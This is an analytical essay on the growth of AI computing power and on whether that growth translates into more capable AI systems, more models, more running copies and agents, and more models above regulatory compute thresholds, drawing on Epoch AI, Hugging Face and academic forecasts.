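The second row agrees well with company reports. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. The first row is more sensitive to the period chosen. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. That cost includes energy and hardware, with the price of the hardware spread over its useful life. Frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, so on these figures spending accounts for about 61% of the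 growth in compute.

Computing performance per dollar improves unevenly. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One of these, the GB300, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful. Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips, so competition could make computing cheaper without any new technology.

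If developers stopped increasing their training budgets and compute per dollar kept growing by a factor of 1.43 a year, training compute would double about every 23 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law. It would grow 6-fold in five years, compared with more than 3,000-fold at the current rate.

Growth from spending is less durable than Moore's law because it needs a bigger budget every year. A developer whose largest run cost $1 billion this year would need about $12 billion in two years and $150 billion in four. Moore's law also required more research effort over time, but that effort doubled only about every ten years, while spending on AI chips at the rate above doubles every 16 months. A company can also cut its budget after one bad year, while engineers keep what they have learned about making better chips.

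So far, the leading developers have kept increasing their spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the annual growth of this spending at 4x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Capital

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that total spending on AI data centres and chips was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June, its *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash their businesses generate in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending.

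The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of operating capacity at the end of that year. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20% and keep quadrupling their compute each year, while the world's stock keeps tripling, would use about 80% within five years. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the supply. For their compute to keep quadrupling, total capital spending would have to more than double every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

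That conclusion seems to conflict with the statement on Epoch's dashboard that current trends "appear set to continue through 2030". Both could be right if the developers can keep expanding their share until then, but the dashboard's statement is a much weaker basis for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

Sources also disagree about how soon money will run short. The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from three cloud companies, called capital the main bottleneck, with a gigawatt of capacity costing as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It identified nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders committed to a buildout Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Of that debt, $34.5 billion was for TPU systems and $15.2 billion was for five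 data centres.

Most of the lenders did not rely on Anthropic alone, however. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, agreed to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of the debt, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. The remaining $4.5 billion of the TPU debt carries an interest rate of 8.5%, against 5.75% for most of the protected debt. So lenders will finance very large projects when a profitable supplier takes on much of the risk. How much lending this can support depends on how much risk suppliers will accept. Anthropic is also an unusually attractive borrower, with annualised revenue that passed $47 billion by May 2026.

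### Chips, memory and electricity

Hardware production can limit growth in the short term, however much companies spend. In a March 2026 analysis, Epoch AI concluded that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit. It found that the supply of logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic, was not the limit. Epoch AI also reports that the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and attributes the tight supply mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. When prices rise, part of any increase in spending covers the higher price instead of buying more computing.

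Large data centres also need a great deal of electricity in one place. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. This implies that computing capacity per watt at the record sites grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

Planned data centres imply slower growth over the next two years. The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100s. The largest that Epoch AI expects by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site would double about every 11 months. Another company could still announce a larger site, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a new one is unlikely to open by then. Developers can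 also divide a training run among several sites, so training runs could grow faster than the largest site.

Epoch AI lists a large power connection, completed interconnection work (the studies and construction needed to join the grid) and permits among the scarce resources that data-centre developers control. Anthropic's five new sites, with a total of 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment, are spread over several developers and power markets so that work can proceed at all of them at once. A slow connection at one site therefore need not delay the others, but spreading out the sites does not increase the amount of electricity available.

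### The length of training runs

Longer training runs have been one source of growth in computing for AI, but they may stop getting longer for reasons that have little to do with supply. A developer who starts training later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run can produce a worse model than a shorter one started later. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

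If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but growth would then depend more on capital and electricity.

### Does ability grow as fast as compute?

"Computing capability" can mean how much arithmetic machines can do or how well AI systems perform tasks. The figures so far cover only arithmetic. To track performance, Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The highest score reached 166 in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

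If training compute kept to its trend over those two years, it grew 25-fold while the index rose by 28 points. A relation of this kind is logarithmic:

index = a + b × log₁₀(compute).

In this formula, multiplying compute by the same factor always adds the same number of points. When compute grows fivefold and ability rises 14 points a year, b is about 20, so a tenfold increase in compute goes with about 20 more points. Better methods probably explain a large part of the rise, because models without the new reasoning methods improved by only 6 points a year. Using the formula to predict ability from compute therefore assumes that methods will keep improving at the same pace.

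The steady rise also depends on the index's scale, which has no natural unit. A step from 138 to 152 may not be as large a practical improvement as a step from 152 to 166. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete scale. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17-fold a year, which is faster than the growth in training compute. By then the best models were approaching the limits of the test, and METR now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

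Ability grows linearly on Epoch's index and exponentially on METR's, over much the same period and for many of the same models. To predict ability from growth in compute, a forecaster therefore has to choose a measure of ability and explain how compute affects it. A hundredfold increase in compute does not imply that AI systems will become a hundred times as capable, or even that capability is a single quantity that can be multiplied by a hundred.

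A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. The six included the two at the top of its index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

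## How does more computing turn into more AI systems?

Two equations, both true by definition, connect computing power to the number of AI systems:

models trained = total training compute ÷ average training compute per model

instances running = total inference compute ÷ average inference compute per instance

Neither predicts anything by itself, because developers and users decide whether extra compute goes into more systems or bigger ones.

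Suppose the developers in one country have 10²⁵ FLOP for training this year and train ten models with 10²⁴ FLOP each. Next year they have four times as much. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training data, so if they double both for every model, each one takes four times the compute and they again train ten. If they keep the old size, they train forty. Or they could use 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one much larger model and train nine more of the old size. That also makes ten models, and the average compute per model has quadrupled even though nine are no bigger than before.

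Published models look most like that last case. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest public platform for sharing AI models, reports that the mean size of downloaded open models rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, a 25-fold increase. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, because most downloads are still of small models, while a minority of very large ones raise the mean.

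Under the first equation, the number of systems can fall even as computing grows. If every developer had matched the frontier's fivefold yearly growth in compute per model in 2025, while the world's AI compute tripled and training kept the same share of it, the number of models trained would have fallen by 40%. More compute leads to more models only if most developers don't try to keep up with the frontier.

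### The falling price of a given capability

Developers can afford more models of a given quality when each one needs less money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide this saving into two parts. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b, which depends on the price-performance of the hardware: b = f_h(i). That budget produces a model with performance p, which depends on how efficient the training methods are: p = f_a(b). Putting the two together gives

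p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys more performance, or the same performance costs less.

Training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years. Estimated improvements in hardware and algorithms roughly account for this. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which gives a factor of 4. Better algorithms halved the computing required every nine months, which gives a factor of 40. Together they give a factor of 160, and algorithms account for nearly three-quarters of it on a logarithmic scale.

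That is a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The example for language models is similar. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

Estimates of how fast costs fall are much higher for running a model than for training one, and they vary widely. Epoch AI found that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year. A talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* puts the fall at 10 to 100 times within six to eighteen months. Taken literally, that is anywhere from 4.6 times a year (tenfold in eighteen months) to 10,000 times a year (a hundredfold in six).

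Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of milestone. When only an expensive flagship model can pass a test, the price of passing it can fall sharply as soon as one small model passes too. The price has less room to fall if cheap models passed the test long ago.

Prices are also an unreliable guide to costs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times as much per unit of output as Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI guesses in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin, while Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs less than four times as much to run as Kimi.

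A lower price per unit of output doesn't always make a task cheaper. The Conffab talk lists three things that raise costs: larger models, the extra text that reasoning models generate, and agents that take 20 to 100 turns to finish one task.

At the low end of Epoch AI's range, a factor of 9 per year, a fixed budget could run 81 times as many copies of equally able models after two years. This assumes that users stay with models of the same ability, but many switch to better ones.

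### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training lets more organisations reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. It also lets each organisation reach a higher level for the same money, which they call the *performance effect*. They took the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to the amount of data a model needs. On a graph of performance against investment, the same improvement can be described as a shift of the curve to the left (the access effect) or upwards (the performance effect).

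Suppose a capability costs $90 million to train this year and the cost falls threefold every year. A company with a budget of $100 million can afford it now. A university with $1 million has to wait five years, until the cost has fallen to $370,000. By then the company's $100 million buys 243 times as much effective compute as it did at the start, and 100 times as much as the university's budget buys. If the company has also multiplied its budget by 3.5 every year, which is how fast the cost of frontier training has been growing, it has more than 50,000 times the university's effective compute.

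A capability can spread widely while the gap between the leaders and everyone else widens. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the largest investors' models and spread to others later, which gives those investors and governments some time to prepare defences.

Leading developers keep their advantage in some markets but not in others. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more barely improves them and small developers catch up. In other markets, the leading company may keep its position even after others match its performance, because it already has customers and economies of scale. Where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, the developer of a slightly better model may earn most of the profit. Falling costs could therefore lead to many developers in some markets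 and very few in others.

Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves plenty for other organisations. But the access effect only increases the number of organisations that *could* train a model. Most of them have little reason to train one of GPT-3's quality when they can download a better one for free.

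### Open weights, copying and modification

Open-weight models let an organisation avoid the cost of training, and the best of them are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag has been four months since January 2026, slightly longer than in October 2025. On tests of hacking ability, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

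The lag depends on which models and tests one compares. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 8 points behind GPT-5.5. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress. All of these estimated lags are far shorter than the university's five-year wait in the example above.

Copying a model takes almost no compute. Kimi K2.6 is a file of about 500 gigabytes at the precision Epoch AI assumes for it, and anyone with a large enough disk can store it. Modifying a model also takes very little compute. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so training a model with 8 billion weights on a further 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations (FLOP). One Nvidia B200 chip running at 40% of its peak speed can do that in nine minutes. A single training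 run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses enough compute for about 200 million such modifications.

Developers already have enough compute to make far more derivative models than anyone wants. The number they make depends mainly on how many people have a use for one and how often somebody publishes a new model worth modifying. This seriously weakens the argument that growth in compute leads to growth in the number of AI systems.

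Derivatives also differ in how much they change the original model. Further training on new data, known as fine-tuning, can change a model's behaviour considerably. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a user adds to the original model, and a merge combines the weights of several models. Quantisation stores the same weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and it is usually meant to preserve the model's behaviour.

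Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped which models were derived from which among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members over five generations. Of the 18 models made directly from IBM's original, 13 are quantisations and only five are fine-tunes. Counting derivatives gives both kinds equal weight, even though quantisation only stores the same model at lower numerical precision, while fine-tuning trains it further.

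### How many models has the public got?

*Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* reports that the platform had 2,126,833 models on 1 October 2025. By late October 2026, its public catalogue, *Models*, listed 3,192,960. The total grew by 50% in almost 13 months, which means it was doubling about every 22 months. Over a similar period, the world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6 times.

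Growth was faster before that. AI World (2025) describes growth shifting from steady to rapid in 2024, as small fine-tuned models became popular and more people could make them. Hugging Face reports that the number of models nearly doubled in 2025, to more than 2 million. This suggests that users added around a million models that year, similar to the increase of about 1.07 million between the two counts above. If users add the same number every year, growth is linear, and the percentage rate falls as the total rises. Two rough yearly figures are too few to show which kind of growth this is, but they don't look exponential.

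The evidence is clearer for the most popular family, Alibaba's Qwen. In a summer 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of the year. At 200 a day, users would add 73,000 a year, which would be growth of 48% in the first year and 33% in the second.

Individual model families eventually stop growing. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest grew along S-curves. Hugging Face puts average engagement with an open model at about six weeks. For the total number of models to keep growing exponentially, developers would have to publish popular new models ever faster, or each new family would have to be bigger than the last.

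Counts differ even for a single model family. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the figure in Hugging Face's summer report. In March, Hugging Face had reported 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 models if everything with a Qwen tag is included. Alibaba may be using a similarly broad definition, and it has an obvious interest in reporting the largest number.

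Most hosted models get very little use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed the platform's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Of 1.88 million models, the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The other million or so had fewer than 200 downloads each.

Only 2,875 models, or 0.15% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face attributes the same share to 200 models, or 0.01%, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also attributes nearly half of downloads to about 200 models. The figure of 200 looks like a misreading, because Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, and 2,875 different models made the list at least once.

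Model downloads are very concentrated. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman found that among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026, the top ten received 24.8% of the group's downloads and the top hundred received 53.4%. The most downloaded model was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255 million downloads. It is a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings.

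Downloads measure use poorly, however. Longpre and colleagues point out that the software package vLLM automatically downloads an old Meta model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run certain tests, although hardly anyone uses that model. Downloads can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

None of these figures include closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, and a stricter definition gives a much smaller total. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) documents a database of just over two thousand models, which analysts selected for research on trends. It defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the top ten by training compute when it came out, and only ten models can be in the top ten at once, however much compute the world has.

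### Running copies and AI agents

The number of running copies is more closely tied to hardware, but it too depends on what is counted. A rack of chips in a data centre typically loads one copy of a large model's weights and uses it for many conversations at once. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6 on racks of 72 Nvidia chips and found that a rack's total output stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users when requests have 8,000 tokens of input, and at about 130 when they have 25,000. The same rack could therefore be counted as one instance or as several hundred. Conversations, or sessions, are the more useful unit because each has its own instructions and data.

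Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens per second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could generate with this model. These chips made up roughly 40% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Dividing the estimates by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch AI assumes users will accept, gives the number of sessions the chips could support if they did nothing else.

| Length of input | Output, tokens per second | Sessions at 35 tokens per second |
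|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (ordinary use) | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent task) | 500 million | 14 million |

The same hardware supports 40 times as many short sessions as long ones. Epoch AI expects capacity at a fixed model size and input length to grow by a factor of 3.4 each year. If all users moved from the shortest requests in the table to the longest, three years of growth at that rate would be needed to restore the original number of sessions.

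Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, write that long tasks with many turns have grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominate commercial inference. Newer hardware offsets some of the added demand. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for agent tasks had grown 4.6 times in a year, nearly twice as much as raw computing power. Its index of that capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

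The amount of text that models process has grown faster still. Google has been processing about ten times as many tokens each year, and so have all providers together, by one estimate. The worldwide total is around 5 billion input and output tokens a second. Since capacity at a fixed model size grows only 3.4 times a year, providers must have used spare capacity, served smaller models or found more efficient ways of running them. Epoch AI thinks that smaller and more efficient models explain much of the growth. But tokens measure how much work the models do, and one agent on a long task can use as many tokens as thousands of people asking short questions.

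Nobody publishes a reliable count of AI agents across companies. Anthropic has had roughly 30,000 running at once on a single internal platform, but one figure isn't enough to calculate a growth rate, and those agents may all be sessions of a few models. If Anthropic's models needed the same hardware as Kimi K2.6, with 130 sessions per rack, all 30,000 would fit on about 230 racks. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough of these chips to fill about 48,000 racks.

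A different figure from Epoch AI does show exponential growth. The value of the coding-agent services that OpenAI's researchers use, at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That rate would multiply it by 4,096 in a year, so it can't last long. The figure also covers only one company, which is unusually keen on agents, and spending could rise because researchers run longer tasks rather than more agents.

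Companies that sell agent software forecast billions of agents within a few years. These forecasts are marketing claims and are hard to check without an agreed way to count agents. Suppose an employee sets up one assistant and starts it 50 times a day, and each run launches ten helpers for a few minutes. That could count as one agent, as 50 if each run is counted separately, or as 550 if the helpers are included too.

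### Organisations using AI

The share of US businesses that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. If that growth were exponential, the rate would be about 35% a year, but the share could double only slightly more than twice before reaching 100%. The eight months of data fit a straight line equally well.

A firm can start using AI without adding a new model, by subscribing to one that already serves millions of other customers. The extra compute this takes depends on how much the firm's employees use the model. The survey question doesn't distinguish a firm with one chatbot account from a firm that runs thousands of agents.

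### Which of these numbers grow exponentially?

The clearest exponential growth is in the capacity to run models and in the amount of text they process. The numbers that would matter most to an inspector either grow more slowly or haven't been measured well enough to show how fast they grow.

| What is counted | Latest figure | Recent growth | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run a model of fixed size | 0.5–20 billion output tokens a second on Blackwell chips | 3.4× a year | Exponential |
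| Tokens processed worldwide | about 5 billion a second | about 10× a year | Exponential so far |
| Public models on Hugging Face | 3.19 million | 1.46× a year | Fast, but possibly now linear |
| Qwen derivatives | 151,448 | 180–210 a day | Linear in early 2026 |
| AI agents in companies | no reliable total | unknown | Unknown |
| US firms using AI | about 22% | 4 percentage points in eight months | Limited to 100% |

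The second step of the argument therefore holds for running copies only if compute per session grows more slowly than the supply of inference compute. The connection is weaker for models and derivatives. There are many more of them than a few years ago, but their number is growing much more slowly than compute, so a forecast that used compute's growth rate would soon be far too high. At that rate, 2.6 times a year, Hugging Face would host about 56 million models by late 2029. It would host about 10 million at its own recent growth rate, or about 6 million if users keep adding a million a year.

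## How many very large models will there be?

Most models on Hugging Face are small, but most of the worry about AI concerns the largest ones. Several laws therefore apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. Training a model of that size costs tens of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it, which makes the number of these models easier to forecast than the number of models in general. Two groups of researchers tried to forecast it in spring 2025.

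### From a compute budget to a number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started with the world's total compute and worked down to individual models:

1. They projected the compute available for all AI work. Total training compute for well-known models had grown 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean had compute for AI growing 3.4 times a year. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which produced a growth rate of 4.1 times a year.
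2. They set aside 40% of this compute for training published models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. They gave each year's largest model a share of the training compute, drawn at random between 5% and 50%, with a median of about 16%.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions observed from 2017 to 2023.
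5. They filled each size range with randomly drawn models until its compute ran out, then counted the models above each threshold. Running this 1,000 times gave them a median and a 90% range.

To divide training compute by model size, let M be the training compute of the year's largest model. The fraction of all training compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is (m/M)^k, where k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of the compute, models between ten and a hundred times smaller use 9%, and so on.

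| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold keeps rising, while the number near the frontier stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025. The table somewhat exaggerates this contrast because its totals are cumulative and still include any models that developers withdraw. The forecast for 2028 is 48 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 15 near the frontier.

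### Why the count grows more slowly than compute

The median forecast adds 22 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years. The total grows by a smaller factor each year (1.96, 1.71, 1.52 and then 1.41). Compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, so it doubles every six months. The number of models takes about a year to double at the start of the forecast and about two years at the end.

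The reason lies in how the forecast divides compute by size. Take k = 1. Models a tenth of the size get a tenth of the compute, but each of them also needs only a tenth as much, so every tenfold range of sizes contains the same number of models. To find that number, let T be the year's total training compute and s the largest model's share of it, so that M = sT. Models with sizes between m and m + dm receive T × dm/M of the compute and use m each, so there are dm/(s × m) of them. Adding these up from M/10 to M gives

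new models within a factor of ten of the largest = ln 10 / s ≈ 2.3 / s.

T cancels out, so the number of models near the frontier does not depend on how much compute there is. With s at its median of 16%, the formula gives 14.6, which matches the forecast.

Adding up from a fixed line L to M instead gives

new models above the line = ln(M/L) / s.

M grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises by the same amount each year. If M grows 4.1-fold a year, that means about 9 more new models each year than the year before, and the running total grows roughly with the square of time. Starting from 23 models in 2024, this simple formula gives 154 by the end of 2028, fairly close to the simulation's 165.

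Under the formula, doubling the training compute in a given year adds only four or five models above the line, but halving the largest model's share doubles the number of models near the frontier. In an example from Kumar and Manning, developers have 10³⁰ FLOP for training. If the largest model takes half of it, there are about 5 models in each tenfold range, and if it takes a twentieth, there are about 56. Having many very large models therefore depends on having many developers with similar budgets, which a growing supply of chips does not guarantee.

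This makes the forecast fairly robust to errors in the growth rate. The world's AI compute grew 2.6 times in the year before November 2026. With growth of 2.6 instead of 4.1 times a year throughout, the formula gives 125 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 instead of 154. Kumar and Manning tried different weights for their two growth estimates, and their median for 2028 moved only between 150 and 195. Giving small models a larger part of the compute made much more difference. With k between 0.5 and 0.7, the median rose to 359, with a range from 205 to 637. (Their paper also prints identical results for two other sensitivity tests that should differ, so at least one of those tables must be wrong.)

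The forecast stays at 14 to 16 models near the frontier because the simulation draws the largest model's share from the same distribution every year from 2025 to 2028. The historical counts are consistent with a stable number, but they vary widely: 7 in 2020, then 19, 16 and 11. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the frontier, as xAI, Inflection and Mistral had recently done, so they made small shares more likely than in the past. That raised the forecast for every year but didn't give it a trend. If new companies kept joining the frontier every year, s would keep falling and the number of models near the frontier would grow.

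### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the compute used in the largest training run from the money invested in its hardware, the computing that each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then projects how many notable models developers will publish each year, how many of those will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and how the rest will be spread over smaller amounts of compute. A model is notable if it meets at least one of several tests, such as setting a record on a recognised benchmark, costing over $1 million to train or having more than a million monthly users.

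Three of these six inputs vary between scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, past trends continue. In the conservative one, companies finish the computing clusters they are already building and then stop increasing their investment. In the aggressive one, investors fund AI in advance because they expect it to automate much of the economy.

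The analysts judged that their first versions of the scenarios needed more electricity than the world could supply, so they cut the 2030 investment by about a third in the median scenario and by about half in the aggressive one, which gave the figures in the table. Even so, training in the aggressive scenario would need around 700 gigawatts in 2030, when they expected AI data centres of all kinds to have about 100. They call this plausible but unlikely. The conservative scenario's ceiling of $30 billion in 2030 now looks low. By September 2026, Epoch AI put the capital cost of a single data centre, the one Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at $35 billion, although not all of that is computing hardware and one training run need not use the whole site.

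Epoch's median forecast is higher than Kumar and Manning's, reaching about 80 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2028, a year before theirs does. Both forecasts grow more slowly than an exponential. Epoch's median triples from 10 to about 30 during 2026, but grows by only about 1.7 times a year from 2028 to 2030.

The number of notable models limits how many very large models there can be. Extrapolating from 2010, Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models will grow 18% a year, doubling about every four years. While the largest models are just crossing 10²⁶ FLOP, the number above that threshold can grow much faster, because a growing share of notable models exceeds it. In this projection, 10²⁶ FLOP is an ordinary size for a notable model by 2030. Once nearly every new notable model exceeds the threshold, the number above it can't grow faster than the number of notable models.

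Even the 18% is uncertain. For 2010 to 2024, a straight line rising by three or four models a year fits the number of new notable models slightly better than an exponential does, and the conservative scenario uses that line. An exponential fits better if the data start in 2000.

The two forecasts agree closely about how concentrated training will be. In Epoch's median scenario, all the notable models together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, so s is about 20%. The formula above then gives 11 or 12 models near the frontier, and Epoch's own figure for 2030 is 11. Unlike Kumar and Manning, Epoch's analysts assumed a rise of 11% a year, but they admit that the historical trend behind it is weak.

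### How well do the forecasts fit the past?

Kumar and Manning ran their simulation for 2020 to 2023, and every historical count fell within the 90% range. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast. I would give it less weight because they took the growth rate, the division of compute by size and the range of shares for the largest model from data for 2017 to 2023, which include all four test years. The test therefore shows that the simulation can reproduce data it was built from.

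The ranges are also very wide. For 2023, the simulation gave a range of 5 to 35 models within a factor of ten of the largest, and the true number was 11. Well-calibrated 90% ranges should miss the true number about one time in ten. These ranges contained it all 24 times, which may mean they are wider than necessary, although several of the 24 were trivial cases where both the forecast and the count were zero.

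Epoch AI ran a fairer test by predicting the number of new models in 2024 from earlier data alone. With data up to 2022, the predictions were off by 5 models on average across four compute thresholds. With data up to 2019, before GPT-3, they were off by 8.5. For comparison, about 20 models passed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. But the test used a simplified version of the method, which extended the trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment. It therefore provides little evidence about the part of the forecast that depends on investment, where the scenarios differ most.

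Both forecasts also cover only the models in Epoch's database of notable models. This hardly matters near the frontier, because a model that expensive is almost certain to qualify as notable, but it matters more for thresholds far below the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. The frontier was then more than 1,000 times that threshold. In the median scenario, the frontier in 2030 would be even further above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the same proportion applied, 235 notable models would mean about 900 models in all.

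Derivative models are missing as well. Epoch counts the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the model it was made from, DeepSeek-V3, as one, because both come from the same original training run. Under EU guidelines that Epoch cites, a modified model counts as new only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning takes. Counting every released variant would give a much larger number.

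### The models known to be above 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI keeps a public list of models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its analysts searched recent releases from the companies with enough hardware, the top of the main leaderboards, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. The list has 33 models. Another 22 are probably below that threshold, but the analysts can't rule them out.

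The total of 33 fits Kumar and Manning's forecast. Their figures are 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, which implies about 34 by mid-2025. But this is an easy test, because the forecast came out only a few months earlier, in April 2025, when Epoch had already counted about 30.

Frontier models passed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute slightly later than expected. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, calculated that they would do so in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year. The first model Epoch recorded above that level was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

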